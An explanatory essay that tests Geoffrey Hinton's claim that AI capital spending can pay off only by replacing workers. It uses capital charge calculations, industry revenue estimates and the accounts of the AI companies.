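# Geoffrey Hinton's claim that big tech's AI spending is a bet on replacing workers

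## What Hinton said and what the claim asserts

Geoffrey Hinton is a British computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for foundational work in machine learning, the field in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Journalists often call him the "godfather of AI". He worked at Google for over a decade, left in 2023, and has since become one of AI's best-known critics, warning that it could wipe out humanity and that it will put a great many people out of work. Technology companies are spending roughly a trillion dollars on data centers and chips. Hinton thinks they can earn it back mainly by selling AI that does people's jobs for less than people cost, so he concludes that the companies are betting on replacing workers.

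He made the argument on 18 November 2025, on stage at Georgetown University in Washington with Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. The Hoya, a Georgetown student newspaper, printed the fullest wording. Hinton asked where "these guys" would get the money, granted that "you can get subscription fees", and said "one of the main sources of money" would be selling people AI that does the work much more cheaply. "And so these guys are really betting on AI replacing people," he said.

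The trillion dollars is capital expenditure, money that a company spends on long-lived assets, here mostly data centers, chips and power equipment. Hinton did not name the companies or the years in that passage. The main spenders are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta, known as hyperscalers because they run very large computing centers. Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*, cited Bloomberg's estimate that the four would spend $360 billion that year and $420 billion the next, so a trillion is a reasonable round number for a few years of building.

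### The date of the remark

The Georgetown remark is often dated August 2026, but Hinton made it in November 2025. The error comes from Fortune magazine's practice of republishing stories under new dates. On 4 December 2025 it ran an article by its reporter Preston Fore, *‘Godfather of AI’ says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2025), which described the Georgetown conversation as "recent". On 16 August 2026 Fortune republished it with light edits, a new date and a new headline, *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2026). The new version places the conversation in November 2025 and mentions the December version at the foot, but anyone who takes the date from the top of the page will get August. Fortune also republished an article on an interview that Hinton gave in September 2025, which is now dated January 2026.

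Sources also disagree on the day of the event. The recap by its host, GU Politics' *AI*, gives "Tuesday, November 19th", but that Tuesday was the 18th. Georgetown University's computer science department gives the 18th, as do two student publications, The Hoya and The Georgetown Voice, the latter in *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025). *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment* (Combs, 2025), a news report from the 19th, also puts the event on Tuesday.

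Fortune's text has another flaw, and this one affects the argument. Both versions of the article quote Hinton's question about the trillion dollars and his sentence about selling AI that does the work of workers, but the ellipsis between them omits his clause about subscription fees. Without that clause, Hinton seems to have overlooked the most obvious way for an AI company to make money, when he brought it up himself.

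### A weak version and a strong version

At Georgetown, Hinton claimed only that replacing labor will be one of the main sources of revenue. This weak version of the claim could still be true if subscriptions brought in a good deal of money, or if some AI companies prospered without displacing any workers.

Hinton had made a stronger claim less than three weeks earlier, on the Bloomberg TV program Wall Street Week on 31 October 2025. The interviewer asked him whether investments on this scale could pay off without destroying jobs. "I believe that it can't," he replied, as Ma reported, adding that "to make money you're going to have to replace human labor." Because he was describing job replacement as necessary, "AI spending only pays off if it replaces workers" is a fair summary of what he told Bloomberg, but it overstates what he told Sanders.

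It is unclear whether Hinton himself draws this distinction. In the Bloomberg interview, too, he set chatbot fees aside before turning to job replacement, so by "it can't" he presumably meant that the fees are real but far too small. Other people's summaries of his view differ. The Hoya said he had repeatedly warned that AI cannot be profitable without replacing human labor. Baab (2025), in *The 'godfather of AI' says the AI jobs wipeout is just beginning*, attributed to him the milder view that labor replacement is the strongest financial incentive for adopting AI, ahead of subscription fees and productivity tools.

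The difference determines what could count as evidence. The strong version says that if the investment pays off, AI will have replaced a lot of labor. Neither a crash in which the hyperscalers wrote off half their data centers nor a wave of layoffs at companies that had gained nothing from AI would refute it. It would be refuted if the spending earned a decent return while customers employed as many people as they otherwise would have. The weak version is harder to refute and less informative, because "one of the main sources" could describe a third of revenue or nine tenths of it.

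### Unemployment, profits and fog

Hinton usually pairs his point about investment with a larger prediction about society. In September 2025 he told the Financial Times that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers", and that the result would be "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits". He did not blame the technology for this, saying "that is the capitalist system". These remarks appear in *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment* (Ma, 2026), the January reissue. He told Bloomberg much the same in October, saying that the problem depends "on how we organize society" and that higher productivity in many industries ought to be good news. His forecast therefore assumes that society stays organized as it is now. At Georgetown, according to GU Politics, he closed by saying that society still has an important role in shaping where AI goes.

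The Financial Times remark is about the buyers of AI, rich employers who "use AI to replace workers" and save on wages, whereas the Georgetown remark is about the sellers, who need to recover a trillion dollars. Both groups' gains have to come from the same savings on wages, so employers could see a huge rise in profits while the firms that built the data centers earn a poor return.

Predicting mass unemployment requires a further argument, because people who lose one job normally find another. Hinton accepts that this is what happened with earlier technologies. He also accepts that AI will create some new jobs, but he expects far fewer than it destroys, because a machine as capable as a person could do the new jobs too. That reasoning holds only if AI becomes about as capable as people at all kinds of work. This is a much stronger condition than being able to answer calls in a call center,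 his usual example of work that AI can already take over. AI companies could recover their money by replacing call center and office workers well before anyone found out whether AI would become that capable.

Hinton is not very confident about predicting the future in general. He compared forecasting AI to driving in fog, where the road is clear for 100 yards and invisible at 200. He told Sanders that we can see a year or two ahead, but that ten years out "we have no idea what's going to happen". He told the Financial Times that people who tell you what is going to happen "are just being silly". These caveats fit poorly with "I believe that it can't". Companies expect to earn back the cost of a data center over a number of years, so much of the payback that Hinton was ruling out lies further ahead than he says he can see.

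### Six links

Testing the claim is easier if we separate two ways employers can use AI. *Labor substitution* means using AI to do work that people were paid to do, so that the same output needs less labor. *Augmentation* means using AI to make the people who keep their jobs more productive.

Suppose an insurer employs ten claims clerks at $50,000 each, a wage bill of $500,000 a year. A vendor offers a system for $100,000 a year with which five clerks can handle the claims that used to take ten. The insurer could let five clerks go, save $250,000 in wages, pay the vendor and come out $150,000 ahead. Or it could keep all ten, take on twice the business, and pay the vendor out of the extra income, provided there are enough new customers to be had. The vendor collects $100,000 in either case, and nothing in its accounts would reveal which choice the insurer made. (These numbers are invented,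 but the ambiguity is a real one, and it affects most of the evidence on AI revenue.)

With that in mind, Hinton's argument breaks into six links.

1. **The companies must recover the spending from customers.** Investors can carry an unprofitable project for some time, and the hyperscalers have large profits from older businesses, but sooner or later somebody has to buy what the data centers produce. A complication is that some of the spending may be defensive. If Alphabet builds AI in order to keep people from abandoning its search engine, the return takes the form of revenue that it did not lose, and no worker need be involved.

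2. **Subscriptions and advertising are too small.** Hinton mentioned only fees, but advertising belongs here as well, since it is the main business of both Alphabet and Meta. "Subscription" is a slippery word in this context, because it describes how a customer pays and says nothing about what the customer does with the product. A software firm may subscribe to a coding assistant and then employ fewer programmers. For the link to do its job, it has to refer to revenue that does not come out of somebody's saved wages.

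3. **Wage bills are large enough.** A wage bill is the total that employers pay for labor, whether in a firm, an occupation or a whole economy. This is the attraction of the labor market for anyone with a trillion dollars to recover: hardly any other pool of spending is as big. Some sellers make the point openly. Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate work in general, calls its market potential "absurdly large" and refers to the total income that workers earn.

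4. **AI can do the work for less.** This takes both ability and a low price. The useful measure is the *relative price of AI*: what a customer pays for AI to do a piece of work, as a fraction of the wages that the work used to cost. In the insurer's case it is $100,000 over $250,000, or 40 percent. The cost of checking and correcting the output belongs in the sum too, and it can turn a bargain into a loss.

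5. **Buyers then employ fewer people instead of producing more.** Here the insurer makes its choice. Employing fewer people need not involve layoffs, since a firm can simply stop filling vacancies. Hinton himself allows that things can go the other way in at least one industry. In June 2025 he said that if AI made doctors five times as efficient, people could have five times as much health care for the same price, because there is almost no limit to how much of it they want.

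6. **The companies are knowingly counting on this.** "Betting" describes a state of mind. The companies might profit from labor substitution without having planned on it, or plan on it and lose their money, so the evidence for this link has to come from what they say and how they sell.

Links 1 to 4 determine whether AI sellers get paid out of wage bills, and link 5 determines what happens to the workers. The weak version requires link 5 to hold for a large share of AI sales, but it does not require link 2. The strong version requires much more, because subscriptions, advertising and customer spending on augmentation must all fall short. Hinton gave a reason for thinking that labor replacement is where "the big money" is, but in his remarks from this period he gave none for thinking that augmentation could not also be big money. This is the largest gap in his argument as he stated it.

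Sanders had jumped from link 4 to link 5 the month before the Georgetown event. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, a Senate HELP Committee minority staff report that he commissioned and released on 6 October 2025, warned that AI and automation could replace 97 million US jobs within ten years, more than half the country's total. The staff asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rate how far machines could automate each of 15,638 work tasks in the next decade, converted the ratings into a percentage of workers displaced in each occupation, and multiplied that by the number of people employed there in 2023. The figure therefore presents a language model's guess about what machines will be able to do as a count of lost jobs. It doesn't account for what the automation would cost, whether cheaper output would attract more customers, or what new work might appear. The staff acknowledged the "inherent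 limitations" of ChatGPT and described the figure as one potential future, and it should carry very little weight as a forecast.

The same document is more useful on link 6, because the Senate HELP Committee minority staff also collected what companies say when they sell automation. Salesforce, which makes business software, advertises a "digital labor" platform that can lower costs. Artisan, a startup, tells employers to "stop hiring humans", and the self-driving truck company Aurora promises to cut its customers' driver costs by roughly 24 to 40 percent. These firms are plainly selling labor substitution, but none of them is a hyperscaler. The staff's Amazon quote came from a message in which its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that he expected AI to shrink Amazon's own corporate workforce. That is evidence about Amazon as an employer and a user of AI, and only indirectly about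 how it expects to recover its data center spending.

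## How much revenue the spending needs

In November 2025, Hinton's trillion dollars could have referred to either of two things. One was construction by the four largest hyperscalers. At the pace that Bloomberg then expected, their total from the start of 2025 would pass a trillion during 2027. The other was the set of deals that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had announced with cloud companies and chipmakers. Myers West, in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, put these at over a trillion dollars, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. (Sarah Myers West co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group that is critical of the industry.)

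Adding the two together could count the same data center twice, once as Oracle's capex and again as OpenAI's commitment, because many of OpenAI's deals are promises to rent computers that other companies build.

### The bill since November 2025

The hyperscalers have spent much more than Bloomberg expected. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the companies' own guidance for 2026 at three points in the year. The first and last of these were:

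| Company | 2026 capex, January guidance | 2026 capex, October guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| All four | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

The October total is about three quarters higher than the $420 billion Bloomberg had expected for 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put the total at as much as $828 billion by including up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Some of this spending is not for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter. Still, Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion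 dollars in 2027, which would be Hinton's whole sum in one year.

Forecasts for the rest of the decade are several times larger. According to *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026), JPMorgan expects $5.5 trillion of AI-related capex worldwide through 2030. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives an analyst consensus of $5.3 trillion by 2030 for five companies, the four above plus Oracle. These similar totals don't corroborate each other much, because the first covers AI spending by all companies, while the second covers all capex by five.

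Some of this future spending is already under contract. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of commitments by the same five companies at the end of October 2026. About $1.3 trillion is leases that have yet to begin, some of which run for 30 years. The other $1.9 trillion is various orders, some for things other than data centers, such as content. These commitments overlap with the capex forecasts, since a server on order today becomes capex when it arrives.

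Until recently, the money for AI spending came mostly from the hyperscalers' older businesses. Free cash flow is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. For the four hyperscalers together, it was $62 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, which Fitzgerald calculates is 70 percent less than a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, but not at Microsoft. At the current pace of building, the companies need outside money, although they are not losing money. Microsoft earned nearly $134 billion in its latest fiscal year, and the others could restore their cash flow by building less.

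JPMorgan expects borrowing to cover $4.1 trillion of its $5.5 trillion estimate, Estrada reported, and lenders already finance more than 85 percent of the cost of the average project. Myers West described deals that keep debt off a technology company's balance sheet by having a separate legal entity borrow the money and own the data center. Meta, for example, owns 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings once they open.

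Debt makes link 1 stricter. A company that builds with spare cash can wait a long time for a return, and if none comes it has mainly disappointed its shareholders, but a borrower has to make payments on schedule. S&P Global says the main risk is that companies switch from cash to debt before returns have justified the spending, although it does not think the financing is yet as fragile as it was in the dot-com boom. Hinton was right that somebody has to pay for the data centers, and the growth of debt means the revenue is needed sooner.

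### The annual capital charge

The yearly revenue that capex requires depends on the *annual capital charge*, the sum that pays back an investment over its useful life and gives the investor a stated return. A trillion dollars of capex therefore does not require a trillion dollars of revenue a year.

Suppose a company spends K on equipment that lasts n years, and its investors want a yearly return of r. A dollar that arrives in a year's time is worth 1/(1 + r) today, a dollar that arrives in two years is worth 1/(1 + r)², and so on. The equipment earns its keep if n equal payments of A are together worth what it cost:

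K = A/(1 + r) + A/(1 + r)² + … + A/(1 + r)^n

Summing the series and solving for A gives

A = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

A $1 trillion investment needs about $264 billion in income a year to earn a 10 percent return if the equipment lasts five years. If the equipment lasts 15 years, the investment needs about $131 billion a year, or roughly half as much.

If investors accepted a 5 percent return instead of 10 percent, the annual charge on five-year equipment would fall only from $264 billion to $231 billion, because $200 billion of the charge repays the original $1 trillion. The lower return would have a larger effect with 15-year equipment, cutting the charge from $131 billion to $96 billion.

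The revenue needed depends heavily on how long the chips last. A building or a power line can serve for decades, but an AI chip may be worth replacing while it still works if a newer one does the same job with less electricity. Alphabet told investors in October 2026 that about 65 percent of its recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35 percent went on data centers, with useful lives of seven to 40 years.

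Suppose a trillion dollars is divided in those proportions, and the data centers last 20 years. The yearly charge is then $149 billion for the servers and $41 billion for the data centers, or $190 billion in all. If the servers are worth running for only three years, the total rises to about $302 billion. Nobody knows which total is closer, because companies have not run AI chips on this scale for long enough to find out.

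Revenue has to cover running costs as well as the capital charge. Electricity is a smaller part of running costs than news coverage suggests. JPMorgan's November 2025 forecast covered 122 gigawatts of new data centers. At an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour, the electricity to run them all around the clock would cost about $75 billion a year, well below the capital charge on the roughly $5 trillion they would cost to build. But AI companies also have to pay researchers, salespeople and support staff. If running costs take 30 cents of every dollar that customers pay, revenue has to be about 1.4 times the capital charge (1/0.7).

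When an AI developer pays a cloud company for computing, the payment is revenue to the cloud company but a cost to the developer. The industry as a whole can therefore recover its spending only from customers outside it. Myers West warned about "circular spending deals", in which AI companies invest in and buy from one another. Such deals can make the industry's income look larger than it is.

### JPMorgan's $650 billion

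The best-known estimate comes from a JPMorgan report of 10 November 2025, eight days before the Georgetown event. JPMorgan estimated that a 10 percent return on AI investments through 2030 would require "~$650 billion of annual revenue into perpetuity", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*. That is equivalent to $34.72 a month from every iPhone user, though JPMorgan expected most of the money to come from corporations and institutions, out of their productivity gains from AI.

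The bank's asset management arm repeated the figure in January 2026. Aliaga (2026), in *How is AI being monetized?*, called it feasible but "a high bar that assumes sustained, broad-based adoption". (JPMorgan's June 2026 forecast of the hyperscalers' capex for that year also happened to be $650 billion. The two numbers have nothing to do with each other.)

Neither the quoted sentence nor Aliaga's summary gives the asset life or profit margin behind JPMorgan's $650 billion, but the capital charge formula can narrow down the possibilities. At a 10 percent return over 15 years, the annual charge on an investment of about $5 trillion is $657 billion, which is almost exactly JPMorgan's number but leaves nothing for running costs. If the assets last only five years, the annual charge is $1.3 trillion, about twice as much.

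The phrase "into perpetuity" suggests another reading, in which the assets never wear out and need to earn only 10 percent of their cost each year, or $500 billion on $5 trillion. That would leave $150 billion a year for electricity, staff and new equipment, which isn't enough. If 65 percent of the $5 trillion went on servers that last six years, replacing them at the original price would cost about $540 billion a year. Chips get cheaper for a given amount of computing, so the actual replacement bill might be a good deal smaller, but it would have to be far smaller to fit within the $150 billion alongside electricity and staff.

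On either reading, $650 billion looks like the low end of the range. With Alphabet's mix of assets and 20-year data centers, the capital charge on $5 trillion is about $950 billion a year, and annual revenue would have to reach almost $1.4 trillion if running costs took 30 percent of it. JPMorgan may have had good reasons for a lower figure, such as a larger share of long-lived power equipment in its total.

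### Two estimates by rule of thumb

Other forecasters have skipped the capital charge and multiplied spending by a fixed ratio. In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, took Nvidia's expected yearly chip revenue of about $150 billion and doubled it, because chips are about half the cost of a data center. He doubled it again to leave the companies using the chips a 50 percent gross margin, and concluded that they needed $600 billion a year in revenue. Chip sales have since grown far beyond what he assumed, so his figure is now mainly of historical interest.

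The consulting firm Bain estimated in its *Technology Report* (2025) that meeting demand for AI computing in 2030 would take about $500 billion of capital investment a year. Cloud providers have been able to sustain about $1 of capital investment for every $4 of revenue, so Bain concluded that the industry would need $2 trillion of annual revenue.

That is much more than the capital charge. A company that spends $500 billion every year on equipment with a six-year life eventually has six years' worth of equipment in service. At a 10 percent return, the charges on all of it come to about $690 billion a year, roughly a third of Bain's figure. The other two thirds would have to cover running costs, staff, product development and any extra profit. Cloud companies may well have needed that much in the past, but if AI needs more hardware per dollar of sales than older cloud services did, a revenue-to-spending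 ratio of four overstates the revenue required.

Bain also asked where $2 trillion could come from. It assumed that companies would move all their on-premises computing budgets to the cloud, that using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research and development would save about 20 percent of those departments' budgets, and that companies would reinvest all of those savings. The total still fell $800 billion short. Some of the savings would presumably come from wages, so Bain's estimate already included some replacement of workers. But Hinton has in mind much more replacement than a 20 percent saving in four departments would involve.

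A year later the numbers had tripled. *Generate $6 trillion in annual revenue or face a major collapse* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Bain now thinks AI spending is heading toward $1.5 trillion a year. At the same ratio of revenue to spending, that would require $6 trillion in annual revenue by 2031. Existing applications could bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion of that, according to Open Magazine's *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031*. New products, autonomous systems and robotics would have to supply the rest.

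Bain's *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026) argues that AI "must do more than boost productivity" and has to open up new sources of growth. Those new sources can also replace workers, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Hinton. A driverless truck, for example, is a new product and an autonomous system that does a truck driver's work. Bain's prediction that the money will come from innovation leaves open how much of that innovation will consist of replacing people.

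### From revenue to jobs

How much work would AI have to take over to bring in such sums? Let R be the sellers' annual revenue and q the share of it that they earn by replacing labor. If p is the relative price of AI (40 percent in the insurer's case), then every dollar of this revenue corresponds to 1/p dollars of wages. Dividing by w, the yearly pay for a job, gives the number of jobs' worth of work:

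work replaced = qR / (p × w)

If all of JPMorgan's $650 billion came from replacing labor (q = 1) and AI cost a quarter of the wages it replaced (p = 0.25), customers would replace $2.6 trillion of wages. At $80,000 a year per job, that is the equivalent of 32.5 million jobs. If AI cost half as much as the workers (p = 0.5), the number would fall to about 16 million.

The sellers have to reach a fixed sum, so if they charge less for each job, they need to take over more jobs. Customers benefit from the lower price. At p = 0.25, they pay $650 billion and save $1.95 trillion, before any costs of checking and correcting the AI's work. This is the sort of gain Hinton had in mind when he predicted a huge rise in profits.

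The result is very sensitive to pay. Eighty thousand dollars is a plausible cost for an office worker in a rich country, but much call center work, Hinton's own example, is done in places where people earn a fraction of that. At $10,000 a job, the 32.5 million jobs become 260 million. The result is also sensitive to q. Under the weak version of Hinton's claim, replacing labor might bring in only a third of the revenue, which would cut the original 32.5 million to about 11 million.

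Both the revenue and the wages are annual, so 32.5 million jobs' worth of work would sustain $650 billion of revenue every year, without AI having to take over another 32.5 million jobs' worth each year. These numbers also don't measure job losses, because the formula gives the same answer whether the insurer dismisses its five clerks or keeps them.

Wage bills are large enough to supply the money, so link 3 holds. The International Monetary Fund put world output at about $117 trillion in 2025, and the International Labour Organization estimates that a little over 52 percent of world income goes to labor. That makes world labor income roughly $61 trillion a year. This figure overstates what employers could save, because it includes the earnings of self-employed people such as small farmers, but the $2.6 trillion of wages in the calculation above is only about 4 percent of it. Even if all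 those jobs were in the United States, where employers pay roughly $15 trillion a year in wages and benefits, their wages would be about 17 percent of the national wage bill, though cutting that much would be an enormous upheaval.

### The same revenue from augmentation

Now suppose that AI replaces nobody and makes all labor 10 percent more productive. As a first approximation, the extra output is worth what it would cost to hire 10 percent more labor, or about $6.1 trillion a year worldwide. To earn $650 billion, AI sellers would have to collect about 11 percent of that gain.

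For an employee who costs $80,000, the gain is $8,000 a year, of which the sellers would need about $850. J.P. Morgan Asset Management reports that large firms already spend roughly $1,000 to $3,500 per employee on software each year, so another $850 would be a substantial but not absurd increase. The sellers would need a larger share of the gain if poor countries contribute little. With American workers alone, the gain would be about $1.5 trillion and the sellers would need 43 percent of it, or close to $3,500 for each $80,000 employee. Firms would have to at least double what they now spend on software.

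Goldman Sachs analysts, quoted in Fortune (2025), made a related estimate that was optimistic. They put the present value of the capital revenue from AI productivity gains in the United States at $8 trillion, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion. The central figure is well above the roughly $5 trillion of planned investment, and the low end about equals it. However, capital revenue goes to the owners of all kinds of businesses, so AI sellers would get only part of it. Productivity can also rise either because the same workers produce more or because fewer workers produce the same amount, and Goldman's estimate doesn't show which would happen.

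The table below applies both calculations to each revenue figure. The middle columns show the results if all revenue comes from replacing jobs that pay $80,000, and the last column shows the result if all of it comes from a 10 percent rise in the productivity of the world's labor.

| Revenue needed per year | Jobs' worth of work, AI at a quarter of wages | Jobs' worth of work, AI at half of wages | Share of a 10% productivity gain |
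| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $131 billion ($1 trillion over 15 years) | 6.6 million | 3.3 million | 2% |
| $264 billion ($1 trillion over 5 years) | 13 million | 6.6 million | 4% |
| $650 billion (JPMorgan) | 32.5 million | 16 million | 11% |
| $1.3 trillion ($5 trillion over 5 years) | 66 million | 33 million | 22% |
| $6 trillion (Bain, for 2031) | 300 million | 150 million | 98% |

For the trillion dollars that Hinton mentioned, the strong version of his claim finds no support here. Sellers could cover the capital charge by collecting a few percent of a modest productivity gain, and nothing in the sums requires anybody to lose a job. To rescue "I believe that it can't", he would need a separate reason to think that AI won't make workers 10 percent more productive, or that competition will stop sellers from keeping even a small share of the benefit. (Augmentation does not guarantee that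 jobs survive, either. If customers want no more output than before, an employer whose staff become 10 percent more productive needs about 9 percent fewer of them.)

But his claim becomes more plausible as the required revenue rises. At $1.3 trillion a year, sellers would have to take more than a fifth of the value of a worldwide productivity gain, and at Bain's $6 trillion they would have to take practically all of it, leaving employers no reason to buy. Revenue on that scale would need much larger productivity gains, new products that consumers pay for themselves, or so much labor replacement that link 3 becomes less plausible too. If AI costs a quarter of the wages it replaces, earning $6 trillion this way would mean replacing $24 trillion of wages, about two fifths of what the world's workers earn.

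## Where AI revenue comes from and what companies tell investors

The second step in Hinton's argument is that subscriptions and advertising are too small to pay for the data centers. Company accounts can be used to test this only partly, because they record how customers pay for AI and roughly how much, but not whether customers spent less on wages to pay for it.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published the most detailed accounts. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that an American company files before it first sells shares to the public, dates from 26 October, and the company added third-quarter results a week later. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about thirteen times as much as a year earlier, according to a CNBC story quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). Most of its $104 billion net loss over the same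 months is an accounting entry, recorded because Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and their value rose along with the company's.

Metered use brought in $26.3 billion of Anthropic's revenue, or 79 percent, and subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. Metered customers pay by the token, a chunk of text a few characters long. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model costs $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes. These customers are largely programmers and businesses running agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. An agent may call the model hundreds of times in one job, so the bill can grow even if the number of people using the product doesn't. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* named Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits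 software, as the biggest driver of growth.

The $6.9 billion of subscriptions mixes individuals, who pay $20 to $200 a month, with companies that buy seats for their employees at $20 to $125 a month. Personal subscriptions must therefore be well under a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. (PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) put business customers at 80 percent of revenue in June. That is close to the 79 percent for metered use but measures something else, since businesses also buy seats and a lone programmer can pay by the token.)

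OpenAI depends much more on consumers. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 70 percent of its revenue came from them, although only about one ChatGPT user in twenty paid. Its current revenue is less certain because it has not published a prospectus. In *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run-rate revenue of about $100 billion in July 2026, meaning the latest month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year. Sacra's July estimate for Anthropic alone was $65 billion, which would leave $35 billion for OpenAI. Subtracting one firm's estimate from another's is imprecise, though, and OpenAI's true figure could easily be $10 billion higher.

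Hinton was right that consumer fees alone will not pay for the data centers. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August. If a tenth of them paid $20 a month, OpenAI would collect $24 billion a year. Even if all of them paid, which is implausible, the total would be $240 billion, far below JPMorgan's $650 billion. OpenAI has also begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT's free version and its cheapest paid one, while Anthropic has promised to keep them out of Claude.

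In November 2025, the bank HSBC did not expect OpenAI to make a profit before 2030 and thought the company might need more than $207 billion to support its growth, Fore reported. OpenAI would have to raise that money from investors and lenders over several years, so the figure can't be compared directly with an annual revenue figure like JPMorgan's.

### Money that AI companies pay one another

Anthropic owns very little hardware. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 at only $482 million. Anthropic rents its computers from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and in the third quarter it spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. Adding this to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion would give almost $27 billion of "AI revenue", although Anthropic's customers paid only $17.0 billion.

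Some of those customers also sell AI products. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, bought Claude until Anthropic entered the same market, and then moved much of its spending to OpenAI. What a law firm pays for Spellbook already includes what Spellbook pays for models, so a careful count of AI revenue would include only the law firm's payment.

J.P. Morgan Asset Management observed in early 2026 that the hyperscalers had already made money from AI indirectly through higher cloud demand, with cloud revenue up more than 25 percent in a year. But some of that demand comes from AI developers spending their investors' money. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that about 45 percent of its $625 billion in contracted future sales came from OpenAI.

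In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic spent $1.72 on computing for every dollar of revenue. Investors had to cover the difference, including Google, which also rents it computers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) calls the industry "Big AI's circular economy", a description that fitted Anthropic well in 2025. A year later, the company was spending 57 cents on computing per dollar of revenue, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. Customers now pay Anthropic's computing bills, which supports link 1 and counts against the argument in the August essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that both companies are unsustainable as private firms.

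The bills are about to get much larger, however. Anthropic has made about $895 billion of purchase and lease commitments, some of which run to 2045. It owes $69.8 billion of that in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of the $630 billion in contracts that Tully examined. Mills (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that customers can cut their usage relatively quickly while Anthropic's minimum payments continue. Anthropic has $132 billion in cash and short-term investments to fall back on, but its revenue must keep growing for customers to go on covering the cost.

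Anthropic's spending on rented computing is also small compared with what its cloud providers spend on building capacity. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud division alone had capital expenditures about five times what Anthropic spent on computing from all its suppliers.

### Better advertising without selling AI

Meta and Alphabet can earn a return on AI without selling it. They use AI models to select the posts, videos and ads people see, and better selection leads to more clicks and purchases, so advertisers will pay more. In July 2025 Meta told investors that a new advertising model had raised conversions (purchases or sign-ups by people who saw an ad) by about 5 percent on Instagram and 3 percent on Facebook.

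The two companies sold a little under half a trillion dollars of advertising in 2025, so each 1 percent that AI adds is worth about $5 billion a year. This matters most for Meta, the only one of the four hyperscalers without a cloud business. With the mix of assets from the previous section, its 2026 capex of about $140 billion carries an annual capital charge of about $27 billion, or 13 percent of its 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion. A 5 percent revenue gain would fall well short of covering that charge, and another year of building adds another charge. Still, Meta's revenue grew by more than 20 percent in 2025, so 13 percent isn't an unrealistic target.

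Meta is therefore a plausible counterexample to the strong version of Hinton's claim, because it might recover its spending without selling anybody a replacement for a worker. Outsiders can't tell how much it has recovered so far, because its accounts don't separate the effect of AI from the effects of a growing economy or of showing more ads. Meta's use of AI may also threaten some jobs. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in May 2025 that advertisers would eventually not need to supply any creative work, which many people at advertising agencies do for a living.

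### How far short the revenue falls

The table sets out the sources of revenue and marks which of them can go into a total without counting the same dollar twice.

| Source | What the figures show | Include in the total? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer subscriptions | Most of OpenAI's revenue in 2025; part of Anthropic's $6.9 billion in nine months of 2026 | Yes |
| Business seats | The rest of Anthropic's $6.9 billion | Yes |
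| Metered use | $26.3 billion at Anthropic in nine months of 2026 | Yes, unless the buyer resells it |
| Ads in chatbots | OpenAI is running tests | Yes |
| Cloud rental by AI developers | Most of Anthropic's $18.8 billion computing and infrastructure cost in nine months of 2026 | No, since customers or investors supplied the money |
| Better ads at Meta and Alphabet | About $5 billion a year for each 1 percent gained | Yes, though nobody buys AI |

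Anthropic's $68 billion and OpenAI's $35–45 billion add up to somewhat more than $100 billion a year, about a sixth of JPMorgan's $650 billion. This total understates the whole industry's AI revenue because it leaves out what Microsoft, Google and others earn from their own AI products, which those companies report together with older software and cloud services.

The gap is smaller when measured against Hinton's trillion dollars, which is roughly what the four hyperscalers will have spent between the start of 2025 and the end of 2026. The capital charge on that spending is about $190 billion a year. Covering it would take about $270 billion in annual revenue if running costs use up 30 percent of revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales are around two fifths of that $270 billion.

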